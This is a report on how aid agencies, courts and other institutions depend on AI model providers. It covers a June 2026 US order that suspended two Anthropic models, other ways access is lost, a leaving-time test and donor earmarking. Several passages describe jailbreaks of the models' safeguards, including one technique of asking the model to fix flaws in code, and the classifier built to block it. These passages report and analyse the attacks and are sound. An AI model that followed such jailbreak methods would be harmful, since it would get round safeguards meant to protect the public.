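# Can institutions that depend on AI stay independent of their model providers?

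## What independence from a model provider means

An organisation depends on a model provider when it does its work with an artificial intelligence (AI) model that another company trains and controls. Most of these are large language models, which learn from large collections of text and can translate, summarise, draft and answer questions. The best-known providers, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, are American. Aid agencies, courts, ministries and companies use their models for everyday work, which raises the question of whether those organisations can still decide for themselves what they do, for whom and on what terms.

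Humanitarian agencies can help define independence from a model provider, because they have treated independence as a working principle for decades and have long dealt with donors and suppliers who attached conditions to their help.

### An aid agency's ordinary day

Picture a mid-sized agency with an office in a country at war. Real organisations have reported every kind of task in its day.

In the morning, staff who do not read Arabic use an AI translator to read the complaints and questions that arrive in Arabic. ReliefWeb, the UN's website for crisis reports, recently tried AI-assisted translation with the firm Dataminr, because much high-priority reporting in Arabic, Portuguese and Ukrainian never reaches such sites. According to a customer story published by Anthropic, Mercy Corps, which has more than 200 programmes in over 35 countries, uses the model Claude to handle feedback from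 the communities it serves.

The next step is a needs report, which sets out who lacks food, water or shelter. The Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence in 2025?* (2025) draws on an interview with an aid worker in Yemen whose team prepares needs assessments with AI. The team also used AI to build a spreadsheet template that removes duplicate names from the list of people due to receive aid, and was careful never to upload the list. Staff at the UN refugee agency drafted part of its 2026–2029 strategy for Bangladesh with an internal assistant named SHAPE, then double-checked the data and the results (UNHCR, 2026).

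*How are humanitarian organisations using AI for research*, by Edwards, Cryan and Ali-Asghar-Lokhandwala, describes an Austrian Red Cross unit that collects background for asylum cases on the countries asylum seekers come from. The unit writes short summaries in English and German using a version of ChatGPT that was fine-tuned, or given extra training, for that job. Human reviewers check the summaries and have caught details that the model invented.

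*How are humanitarians using AI in 2026?* (Parkinson, 2026) quotes a Sudanese responder as saying that since the war began, "we have relied on artificial intelligence to meet donor requirements." Losing the model would disrupt the group's paperwork and put its funding at risk.

The officer who pressed "translate" that morning saw only a software vendor's screen, but the vendor depended on a model provider. The Star's *AI could help scale humanitarian responses* (2024) describes chatbots that the International Rescue Committee was testing in El Salvador, Kenya, Greece and Italy. The customer service software came from Zendesk, and the models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The model provider depended on the owner of the data centre. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, is giving ReliefWeb $25,000 in credits and the help of its engineers so that the site can apply generative AI to its reports.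 The data centre runs on specialised chips, most often from the American firm Nvidia. Each of these companies has a home government that can forbid it by law to serve a customer or a country.

So translating one complaint can depend on five outside parties, and the agency may have a contract with only one of them. The vendor, the provider and the cloud owner can each stop the service at once, because it runs on machines or accounts they control. If a chip maker stops selling, existing data centres keep running, and the agency would feel the effect later, through shortages or higher prices. A government acts through the companies and can affect several of them with one order.

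### Three ways to get a model

How many of those parties matter depends on how the agency obtained the model. With hosted access, staff use it over the internet on computers that the provider or a cloud company runs. ChatGPT and Claude usually work this way, and the company can shut off the agency's access.

Many agencies get a model through software they have already bought, without choosing the model. Coppi (2026), in *Reinventing humanitarian aid procurement for the age of AI*, interviewed 70 people in and around the sector for the digital rights group Access Now and concluded that AI mostly enters aid organisations through updates and add-ons to existing products. In a webinar reported by Parkinson, Daniela Weber of NetHope, a non-profit technology consortium, said that staff will meet AI "by choice, or because the tools you're using have AI built in". An agency in this position may not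 know whose model it uses, and its only contract is with the software vendor.

Some companies release open weights, which means anyone can download the numbers that a model acquired in training, usually under a licence. The Humanitarian Leadership Academy describes an international organisation in Lebanon that took an open-source model, trained it further on its own security protocols and terminology, and put it on a local server with no connection to the cloud. Staff use it daily to interpret technical documents and explain security incidents. No provider can switch that copy off, though the organisation has to supply the computers and the skill to run it.

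An agency's own name on the screen doesn't reliably show which of these kinds of independence it has. The International Rescue Committee publishes most of the code of its Signpost AI platform under a licence that keeps that code open. Coppi points out that the platform's information assistant still relies on models that private companies train and maintain, and is only as good as those models.

### How common the dependence is

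The best figures come from two surveys by the Humanitarian Leadership Academy, which trains aid workers, and the non-profit Data Friendly Space. They surveyed 2,539 people in 144 countries and territories in May and June 2025. The Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence?* (2026) reports the repeat survey, conducted in January 2026 with 1,729 people in more than 120 countries.

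| Share of respondents who | 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| have used AI for work | 93% | 95% |
| use it daily or weekly | 70% | 75% |
| use commercial tools such as ChatGPT or Copilot | 69% | 68% |
| say AI is widely integrated in their organisation | 8% | 9% |
| say their organisation has a formal AI policy | 22% | 23% |

In January 2026 nearly a third also used AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. Local organisations had the highest daily use, yet only 13% of their respondents reported a policy, compared with 31% in international NGOs and 39% in UN agencies.

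The surveys probably overstate how many aid workers use AI. Respondents volunteered, mostly through the two organisations' own networks, and the researchers warned in 2025 that such people were probably more digitally skilled and more favourable to technology than the average aid worker. The surveys also count people rather than organisations, so ten colleagues from one agency count ten times, and some may not know their employer's policy. Data Friendly Space owns an AI platform for aid work, an interest its researchers disclosed. Because the two samples differ, the rise of about one point in formal policies is very weak evidence of a real change. The gap of about fifty points between regular use and formal policy is much harder to explain by sampling.

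Having a policy is also a weak sign of readiness. Coppi found that the most common measure was general guidance on acceptable and forbidden uses. An agency can have excellent rules about what staff may type into ChatGPT but no plan for when it is unavailable. Meanwhile, agencies are under pressure to use AI more. Smith (2026), in *UN agencies embrace AI as budgets fall and staff demand rises*, reports that UN agencies are turning to AI for daily efficiency as their resources tighten.

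### Four words that people confuse

An organisation depends on a supplier to the extent that losing or changing the supply would damage its work and a substitute would be slow or expensive to find. Every organisation depends on somebody, and much of this dependence is harmless. An agency that buys pens from one shop, for example, can quickly switch to another.

Self-sufficiency means doing without outside suppliers altogether. Hardly anyone has it. Even the organisation in Lebanon needed somebody else's chips, electricity and trained model.

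An organisation is autonomous if it sets its own aims and rules, even if it lacks the means to act on them. An agency's board may freely decide to serve both sides of a front line and still fail because its registration software stops working. An organisation can also control its technology without being autonomous, as when a state body owns its data centre and everything in it but takes orders from a minister.

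An organisation is operationally independent if it can decide and carry out its own work and no outside party can stop, redirect or set conditions on that work. A hospital that buys electricity from the grid depends on the power company, but if it has a generator and enough fuel, the company cannot stop a surgery by cutting off its electricity.

Independence, under this definition, depends on what an outsider is able to do. A provider that has been generous for ten years can cut off an agency just as a hostile one can, so the agency's safety rests on the provider's goodwill. This standard is too strict for whole organisations, because some government or supplier can always stop them, so it is better to apply it to one task at a time. An agency may be entirely exposed in its translation work and quite safe in its accounts.

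### Why aid agencies need to be independent

The UN's definition is narrower. In 1991 the General Assembly endorsed humanity, neutrality and impartiality as the guiding principles of humanitarian assistance, and in December 2003 it added independence in resolution 58/114. The UN General Assembly's *Strengthening of the coordination of emergency humanitarian assistance of the United Nations* (2004) defines independence as "the autonomy of humanitarian objectives" from the political, economic, military or other aims that "any actor" may have in the areas where aid workers operate.

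That wording could apply to AI providers, because "any actor" is broad enough to include a company and the listed objectives include economic ones. But the resolution protects only aims, and only against parties that have their own aims in the area. A software firm that cancels a service worldwide to save money has no objective in Sudan or Yemen, so cancelling would hardly breach the principle, even if it halted food distribution in both countries. Operational independence also covers this kind of cancellation.

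Humanitarian agencies value independence for practical reasons. OCHA (2023), the UN office that coordinates humanitarian aid, explains that if agencies visibly keep apart from political and military actors, the people in control on the ground are more likely to accept them, and this acceptance gives staff safe and lasting access to those in need. Access then lets staff see for themselves that aid goes to the neediest, which supports the agency's claim to be impartial. The International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement (2023) likewise describes impartiality, neutrality and independence as vital to reaching the most vulnerable. Chatham House (2023), a London policy institute, presents the principles as a way of operating meant to reassure the parties to a conflict.

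On this account appearances matter, because a commander at a checkpoint cannot audit an agency's decisions and goes by what he can see or has heard, including who funds and supplies it. Neither the resolution nor OCHA's note mentions software, so extending the argument to model providers is an inference, but Coppi gives reasons to take it seriously. The International Rescue Committee announced a partnership with OpenAI in May 2024 on education for children in crises. OpenAI has since taken a contract worth up to $200 million with the US Department of Defense, and other leading AI firms have also signed military contracts. An agency could keep full control of its work and still be harder to trust because of its supplier's other customers.

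### What a provider can do

A model provider can refuse a customer, leave a country or retire a product, and customers may lose access for reasons that have nothing to do with them, as in the June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models. States can lose access too. Coppi recounts that in 2025 Microsoft disabled some of the Israeli military's storage and AI services after the company's own review confirmed press reports that a military intelligence unit had stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Many people will approve of that decision, but a provider could cut off an aid agency in the same way.

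A provider can also set conditions on who may use the model, for which tasks and with what data. In *Humanitarian artificial intelligence begins before the model*, Vinck and Pham (2026) expect the default AI in aid work to be a commercial product on private infrastructure, under terms of service that few organisations read, let alone negotiate. Vinck and Pham are the founders of KoboToolbox, a free data collection tool that tens of thousands of organisations use.

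The remaining power is to shape and observe the work while it continues. Coppi describes Tessa, a chatbot that the company Cass supplied to the US National Eating Disorders Association. Tessa originally gave only answers that researchers had written in advance. During a system upgrade, Cass turned it into a generative chatbot, which composes its own replies, and it began giving users potentially harmful answers. The association took it down in 2023. Cass maintained that the contract allowed the upgrade, but the association's leaders said that nobody had told them about it and that they would never have approved it. A plan for outages would not have helped, because the service had kept running throughout.

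Providers will mostly influence institutions in less dramatic ways. Vinck and Pham observe that when AI helps write survey forms, translate answers and sort them into categories, it also affects what agencies ask, keep and notice. Every request to a hosted model also passes through the provider's computers. For that reason, the team in Yemen sensibly kept its list of names to itself.

### Why some customers can push back

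Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik set out the standard theory of such relationships in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). Organisations need resources that others hold, which gives the holders influence over them. That influence depends on how important the resource is, how freely the holder can decide who gets it and how they use it, and how few alternatives exist. The balance between the two sides also matters. Amazon's $25,000 in credits is useful to ReliefWeb, a UN website, but negligible for Amazon, so a threat by ReliefWeb to leave would have little effect.

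The theory, which became known as resource dependence, also explains why the problem grows when funding falls. Vinck and Pham call AI "the technology of humanitarian austerity." As money shrinks, a cheap tool that saves staff time becomes more important and the alternatives become harder to afford. Several companies now sell capable models, and the International Rescue Committee was using three of them in one pilot. This choice makes it easier to replace the model itself, but it helps less with replacing everything an agency builds around one, such as its prompts, tests, staff habits and links to other software.

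In Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a customer unhappy with a supplier can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or complain and press for change, which he called voice. Suppliers take complaints more seriously when they believe the customer could leave, but if leaving is very easy, the most demanding customers go first and nobody remains to complain. Aid agencies have little voice. Even the most influential told Coppi that they struggled with risks from updates that went beyond what they had agreed to, often because of the contracts and non-disclosure agreements they had signed. An agency that may not discuss its contract cannot easily join with others to improve it. Martin, Sharma and colleagues had already argued in *Digitisation and sovereignty in humanitarian space* (2022) that digital dependencies threaten the sovereignty that international aid organisations claim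 over their own systems.

That leaves exit, and the useful question about exit is how long it takes.

### The leaving-time test

Leaving time is how long an organisation needs to move a task from one model to another and have it working acceptably, which it can know with confidence only by trying. Tolerable interruption is how long the task can stop before serious harm results. Suppose a provider announces that access will end after a period of notice, and the organisation starts to move the same day. The old model works until the notice runs out. The gap in service is then the leaving time minus the notice, or nothing if the notice is longer. The organisation avoids serious harm if that gap is no longer than the tolerable interruption. Against a cut-off, therefore, a task is protected only if

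leaving time ≤ notice given + tolerable interruption.

If there is no notice, the leaving time must fit within the tolerable interruption alone.

Urgency is a poor guide to risk, as two tasks illustrate. The first is translating incoming complaints, some of which report violence and cannot wait more than a day. The second is payroll, where an AI feature in purchased software checks timesheets and prepares payments for staff in several countries. Salaries can be ten days late before people are in real trouble. The one-day and ten-day limits are invented for illustration.

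| Task | Leaving time | Notice | Tolerable interruption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, with a second model already tested | 1 day | none | 1 day | protected |
| Translation, with no second model tested | 14 days | none | 1 day | exposed for 13 days |
| Payroll | 90 days | 30 days | 10 days | exposed for 50 days |
| Payroll | 90 days | 90 days | 10 days | protected |

The urgent task is safe if staff already know that the second model handles the dialect, because text is easy to send elsewhere. Payroll can wait longer but is far harder to move, since the replacement has to fit tax rules, bank formats and personnel records. The agency can improve any of the three quantities by negotiating longer notice, rehearsing the move, or keeping a manual procedure so that work can continue longer without a model. For payroll, a spreadsheet and last month's figures might be enough to pay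 everyone roughly the right amount, which would raise the tolerable interruption from days to months.

The same comparison applies when a provider sets a deadline for accepting new terms. A provider that demands agreement within a month is in effect giving a month's notice, and an agency that can leave in that time is free to refuse. The test doesn't cover silent changes, because they come without notice and the service never stops. The eating disorders association could have had a leaving time of one hour and still learned of Tessa's new behaviour too late.

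## How access to a model can be cut off

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to its two newest models. The company responded by switching them off for all customers worldwide for more than two weeks. Enough is public to follow who made each decision, how much warning customers had and what they could do about it. An organisation needs to know these things for the leaving-time test.

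### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes them as two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against misuse, especially hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations that defend software against attack.

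The trouble came from jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request so that a model does what its safeguards should block. On 10 June a well-known figure claimed on X to have defeated Fable's safeguards, according to Stanciuc (*US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, 2026). Researchers at Amazon had found a method of their own. Word of it reached the administration through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, according to Reddie (*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, 2026).

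At 5:21 pm in Washington on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department ordering it to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models, including Fable 5. The order applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day. Anthropic wrote that the order took effect immediately, while the law firm HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models kept running.

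The letter arrived at 11:21 pm Brussels time, so most customers in the European Union probably learned of the loss on Saturday morning. The order gave the EU no special status. EU companies and public bodies lost both models and regained Fable 5 when everyone else did. Britain asked for an exemption, and The Next Web reported that Washington refused. According to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*, British officials privately conceded that the US had little interest in making exceptions for individual countries.

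On Friday 26 June Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, wrote to Anthropic again. He listed the organisations that could now have Mythos 5 without a licence, and allowed their foreign employees and Anthropic's own to use it too. Reddie, citing the news site Semafor, describes these organisations as major US firms and government agencies. On Tuesday 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Customers who used it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud were promised access "as quickly as possible" but given no date. An aid agency whose software vendor rents the model from one of those clouds would have had to wait too.

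*The Digital Sovereignty Brief #4*, from the newsletter Information Matters, counts the interruption as eighteen days. For most tasks the practical loss was smaller. A team that had started using Fable 5 on launch day could go back to an older Claude model on the same account, probably the one it had used the week before, so switching might have taken an hour. If the order had covered all of Anthropic's models, the same team would have had 90 minutes or less to move to another company.

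Fable 5 also behaved a little differently when it returned. Anthropic had added a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique in Amazon's report. By Anthropic's figures, the classifier blocks that technique more than 99% of the time, but it also stops harmless requests more often during routine programming and passes them to an older model, Opus 4.8. Customers who had tested Fable 5 in its first three days therefore had reason to test it again.

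### The legal tool

The Commerce Department did not publish its June letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* names the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the letter's most likely legal basis. Under that law, the department decides which American goods, software and technology need an export licence. It usually does this through public rules, but it can also privately inform a single company by letter that a particular activity now needs a licence. Lawyers call these "is-informed" letters. The department has used them fairly often to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China.

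According to Axios' *Scoop* on the letter, Anthropic now needed a licence to export the two models, re-export them or transfer them within the United States, and faced financial and civil penalties for doing so without one. The rule on domestic transfers applied to foreigners in the United States. Export law has long treated the release of controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's country, which lawyers call a deemed export.

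Applying this law to a hosted model is legally doubtful in at least two ways. First, the power that Just Security describes concerns activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction, and the letters have normally dealt with particular buyers. The June order covered every foreigner in the world, which Just Security calls unprecedented. Second, as Reddie notes, export law developed around things that cross a border, but the weights of Anthropic's models stay on servers in the United States, and customers abroad only send requests and receive answers. Whether that counts as an export is still debated. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic chose to work with the government rather than test the order in court.

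Only the provider dealt directly with the government. Customers had no copy of the letter and no part in the talks, and their access depended on Anthropic's relationship with the Commerce Department. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. The company promised officials earlier access to its most capable new models, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. According to Bove (2026), Lutnick wrote on X that the two weeks had been spent ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

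The order also restricted access by nationality, regardless of employer. If Anthropic had been able to identify users' nationalities, an American charity would have had to keep its Kenyan translators off Fable 5 while its American accountants continued to use it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls on the nationality of users. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy so that it may collect citizenship data, presumably to comply with the directive. With that data, the company could probably obey a similar order by cutting off only foreigners. In June, American businesses lost the models too, so they had a strong reason to want a quick settlement, but they might not notice a cutoff that affected only foreigners.

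### Was the danger real?

An administration official told Axios that the department acted after another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos. The official said the government had asked Anthropic, without success, to pause the release, and wanted the model locked down for a few weeks while the government's own security systems were strengthened. City AM cites reports that the original aim was to make Anthropic withdraw the models, and that Washington was not targeting Britain or Europe. If so, the ban on foreigners, imposed under an export law, was meant to bring about a general shutdown.

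Anthropic disputed the danger. It said that on 12 June it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It later reviewed Amazon's report, which concerned Fable 5 rather than Mythos 5, and tried the same tasks on other models. Several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. In one case Fable had written code that showed how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. The company also argued that if the government recalled a model for every narrow jailbreak, no leading company could release a new model.

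Anthropic has the stronger argument about the technique itself, because attackers abroad could get the same help from a Chinese model that no American order can recall. However, the tests are Anthropic's own, and the government has published no evidence that would let outsiders compare the two accounts. Officials also had reason to worry about more than this technique. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic rates above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws, and the company expects that somebody will eventually find a jailbreak that opens up a wide range of such abilities. Just Security notes that some observers suspected a different motive because the Pentagon was already in a dispute with Anthropic, but this remains speculation.

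### The customer who sued

Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, California, makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, built on Anthropic's models. Some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. On 23 June it sued the US government in federal court in Washington and asked the judge to cancel the order (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*). In the complaint, the company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Legion claims a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argues that the government exceeded its powers under the export control act and other law (MLex, 2026, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5*).

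"Existential" seems an overstatement, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when it became unavailable, and Legion's developers, including the Canadians, could still use Anthropic's older models. Legion's contract was with Anthropic, but Legion sued the government because Anthropic was obeying a legal order the government had issued.

A week after the filing, the Commerce Department lifted the controls, which left the judge with little to cancel. HSF Kramer still treated the case as open after that. The lawsuit might deter another order, but even if Legion eventually wins a ruling that this one was unlawful, the ruling will come long after the interruption ended, too late to have kept anyone's work going in June.

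### Access by request

On 26 June, the day some American organisations regained Mythos 5, OpenAI released its new model GPT-5.6 to only about twenty partners. The US government had asked for this limit and approved the partners. Officials vetted them one by one, according to Information Matters' *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #3*. OpenAI wrote that this kind of government access process should not become "the long-term default", and it released the model to the public on 9 July.

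The request followed an executive order of 2 June, which invites developers to give the government up to thirty days with their most capable models before release. HSF Kramer notes that the scheme is voluntary and creates no licensing requirement, but doubts that a company can freely decline now that the Commerce Department has shown what else it can do. Nobody lost a working service in the GPT-5.6 case, so it doesn't fail any leaving-time test. But the twenty partners got access about two weeks before everyone else, and the government had a say in choosing them.

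A government can also end an institution's existing access by asking developers to stop providing it. The UK's AI Security Institute tests new models for dangerous abilities, often before release, and had helped to test Fable's safeguards ahead of the June launch. In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not offered the institute the newer Claude Mythos 5.1. Dacombe (2026), in *Britain can't ban its way to AI power*, writes that the institute's early access had always depended on the goodwill of American companies, and that officials now suspected it also depended on the goodwill of the US government. A month later, the Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) gave that suspicion some support. Citing the Telegraph, it reported that the Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share unreleased models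 with the institute, and had now dropped the request. Lawyers can challenge a licensing letter, but the institute had no such document to challenge.

### The International Criminal Court and Microsoft

An American supplier may also have to stop serving a customer if the US government sanctions someone who works there. In February 2025 President Trump signed an order that allows sanctions on officials of the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. The court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, was the first target. Such sanctions forbid American companies to provide services to the named person.

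In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss service. Microsoft said that it had at no point ceased or suspended its services to the court, and that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. Both sides therefore accept that Khan lost his Microsoft account and that the court kept its service. They have not publicly settled whether Microsoft itself decided to close the account or the court closed it to avoid something worse.

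The International Criminal Court wants to replace Microsoft's software on about 1,800 workstations with openDesk, according to heise online's *International Criminal Court Kicks Out Microsoft*, which follows a report in the German newspaper Handelsblatt. The German government's Centre for Digital Sovereignty develops openDesk, a package of office programs, to reduce public bodies' dependence on single suppliers. Heise describes a plan and gives no completion date, so the court can't yet be counted as independent of Microsoft. OpenDesk replaces email and document software, and the court would have to address its dependence on any AI model from an American company separately.

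On 18 August 2026 the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, announced sanctions on the court's president, Tomoko Akane of Japan, and a senior trial lawyer, Abdoulaye Seye of Senegal. He warned that more measures could follow until the court was unable to pursue Americans. According to Willkie's *United States sanctions two ICC officials and issues new general license* (2026), the US Treasury issued a licence the same day that gave companies until 17 September to wind up their dealings with the two. Those thirty days were far more notice than Anthropic's customers had.

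The United States has so far sanctioned only individuals, who can replace an email account within a day. If it sanctioned the court itself, every American company would have to stop serving the court, so a second American provider would not help.

### Other ways to lose a model

Most cut-offs involve no government. The table puts the two government cases next to six others.

| Cause and example | Who decides | Notice | Appeal |
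|---|---|---|---|
| Export order: Fable 5, June 2026 | US Commerce Department | 90 minutes or less | court, or talks by the provider |
| Sanctions: the court's president, August 2026 | US State Department and Treasury | 30 days to wind up | petition to the Treasury |
| Commercial decision: Windsurf, June 2025 | provider | under five days | none |
| Ownership rule: Anthropic, September 2025 | provider | reportedly none | none |
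| Breach of terms: Israeli military unit, September 2025 | provider, after a review | about six weeks of public review | none public |
| Retirement: GPT-4o in ChatGPT, August 2025 | provider | none | complaints, which worked |
| Outage: OpenAI, June 2025 | nobody | none | none |
| Price: Gemini 2.5 Flash, June 2025 | provider | four weeks | none |

Windsurf makes a programming assistant that relied heavily on Anthropic's Claude models. In June 2025 its chief executive, Varun Mohan, announced that Anthropic had cut nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to the models with less than five days' notice. News outlets were reporting that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf had broken no rule, but it lost access because of the expected purchase, which later fell through.

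Three months later, Anthropic barred companies majority-owned by firms based in places where it does not sell, such as China, wherever those companies operate. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore could lose access to Claude without changing its staff, its customers or its use of the model. An aid agency is unlikely to have a Chinese parent company, but it may well have a local partner or contractor that does.

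In August 2025, after a report in the Guardian, Microsoft began its review of the Israeli military unit described in the previous section. It announced the cut-off in late September. The Guardian later reported that the unit had moved its data off Microsoft's servers within days of the first article and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. If that is right, Microsoft's decision had little effect because the unit had been able to leave quickly, at least for storage.

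Unlike the other causes, retirement eventually happens to every hosted model, and providers usually publish a date. Anthropic promises business customers at least 60 days' notice. Users of ordinary apps can get much less. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day. After users protested, OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days, then retired it from the app for good in February 2026 with two weeks' notice.

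Outages are the most common kind of interruption. On 10 June 2025, a routine update to OpenAI's servers disconnected many of its chips from the network, and ChatGPT and the company's service for developers had errors for much of the day. No one had decided to cut off the affected customers, so they could not regain access by persuading someone to reverse the decision.

A price increase can also cut off access, though more slowly. When Google moved Gemini 2.5 Flash out of its trial phase in June 2025, it doubled the charge for text sent to the model. For customers who had used the cheaper mode, which skips step-by-step reasoning, the charge for answers rose more than fourfold. The trial version stayed available at the old price for four weeks. AI prices have mostly fallen over time, and these customers could go elsewhere, but an agency that translates a thousand complaints a day on a fixed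 grant may effectively lose a model it can no longer afford.

These causes call for different preparation. A commercial dispute or an outage usually involves one company, so a tested second provider solves most of the problem. Sanctions against a customer apply to every American provider, so a second American provider would not help. An agency that plans only for dramatic cases such as sanctions will be unprepared for outages and model retirements, which are far more likely to interrupt its work in any given year.

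### What would losing access cost?

British ministers reacted to the June suspension by calling for more domestic capability. In August 2026 the Cabinet Office told the business and science department to urgently assess the effects on the economy and security if British consumers and businesses lost frontier models, the most capable ones available at any time. Lumenova AI's *A Preview of Everyone's Problem* (2026), a software vendor's summary of a Financial Times report, describes the request. The review was due within weeks, but no figure from it is publicly known.

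The events of the summer give such a review little evidence. Information Matters measures the harm from Britain's dependence by the eighteen days without Fable 5 and the twelve days' wait for GPT-5.6, but the harm depends on how much work stopped, and in June very little work can have depended on a model that was three days old. A useful estimate would have to separate at least three losses: the newest model from one company, everything from one company, and everything from American companies. Britain has experienced only the mildest of them. To estimate the others, the government would need to know which hospitals, banks and offices use which models for which tasks, and how long each task can wait. Many of those organisations could not currently tell it.

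A parliamentary committee had pressed the government on the same subject in July. eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence* reports that its chair, Chi Onwurah, warned that without a realistic plan for critical areas Britain could find its access "cut off at the whim of its partners". The committee wanted the government to decide where the country must own the capability and where a partner's is good enough. Owning more would take years. Information Matters notes that London's data centres are short of electricity, and that the government's plan for more public computing power relies on a broker to pool existing clouds, most of them American.

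Researchers at the University of Surrey proposed cheaper steps in a white paper published in August. They want governments to include the loss of frontier AI in national risk registers and public purchasing terms, and to negotiate guarantees of access with each other rather than leave it to commercial contracts. Guarantees between governments fit the June case, in which the provider could not have kept any promise that conflicted with the order. But they would be hard to negotiate, since even Britain, a close ally of the United States, was refused an exemption. A guarantee agreed before a crisis might still work better than a request made during one.

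## How donors' money has steered humanitarian work

Long before aid agencies used AI, they depended on outsiders who could stop or redirect their work. The people they help rarely pay, so governments usually do. Governments and the European Union supplied 78% of the money the UN refugee agency (UNHCR) raised in the first eleven months of 2025, and private donors supplied 17%, according to its *Global Overview* (2025).

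### Free money and tied money

Donors steer humanitarian work mainly by earmarking, or limiting what a grant may pay for. In 2016 large donors and agencies signed a reform deal called the Grand Bargain, which sorts money into four grades. An agency can spend unearmarked money wherever it likes. Softly earmarked money is for a broad purpose, such as a region. Earmarked money usually goes to one country, and tightly earmarked money to a particular project. The refugee agency's accounts show that donors differ considerably in how tightly they earmark.

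| Donor to UNHCR, 2025 | Amount | Unearmarked | Softly earmarked | Earmarked | Tightly earmarked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All donors | $3,101m | 20% | 12% | 28% | 40% |
| United States | $812m | 0% | 10% | 57% | 33% |
| European Union | $317m | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Sweden | $126m | 59% | 17% | 17% | 7% |
| España con ACNUR | $87m | 73% | 1% | 3% | 23% |

España con ACNUR, a Spanish charity, raises money for the UN refugee agency, mostly from the public. Some private donations come with more restrictions. Donors in the United Arab Emirates gave $16 million and tied four-fifths of it to particular projects.

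The agency's unearmarked money totaled $635 million, about 6% of its budget for the year. It can use this money to respond to a crisis that no donor has noticed, or to keep an office open after a donor loses interest. Donors have already chosen the country or project for most of its other money.

Donors have decent reasons for earmarking. Their taxpayers want to know where the money went, and a named clinic is easier to defend than a share of an organization's general budget. But earmarked money is slow to move. Jeremy Lewin, the US State Department official in charge of foreign aid, explained in December 2025 why Washington wanted a new system. If the United States had put $100 million into one part of a country and the need then moved, he said, shifting the money took an entirely new grant.

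Pooled funds are meant to keep individual donors from steering aid. Several donors pay into one fund for a country, and that country's UN humanitarian coordinator decides who receives grants. InterAction's *U.N. Humanitarian Funding Mechanisms*, a briefing by an alliance of American aid groups, explains that a board of donors, UN agencies and charities advises the coordinator, but no donor may choose which project its share goes to. In 2024 local and national organisations received 46% of the money. These country funds were small, receiving about $1.1 billion that year. A separate global fund, the Central Emergency Response Fund, pays only UN agencies and can do so within 48 hours.

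### What happened when the largest donor left

On 20 January 2025, the day he took office, President Trump paused new foreign aid for a ninety-day review. Four days later his government ordered existing programmes to stop work, according to Vigersky's *The Great Aid Recession*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. In terms of the leaving-time test, aid agencies had no notice, and few could find another donor before their patients ran out of medicine. On 10 March, after a six-week review, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government was cancelling 83% of the programmes of USAID, its aid agency.

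US humanitarian contributions were $17.2 billion in 2022, $14.1 billion in 2024 and about $3.38 billion in 2025, according to UN data reported by Le Poidevin (2025) for Reuters. She describes them as contributions to the UN, but they probably include money for charities too, since the State Department says it has given the UN $8–10 billion a year for humanitarian work in recent years. Dividing the contributions by the UN totals in Devex's *How humanitarian funding collapsed in 2025* gives a US share of all humanitarian funding of about 40% in 2022, 38% in 2024 and 16% in 2025. Le Poidevin gives 14.8% for 2025, apparently because she used a later and higher total.

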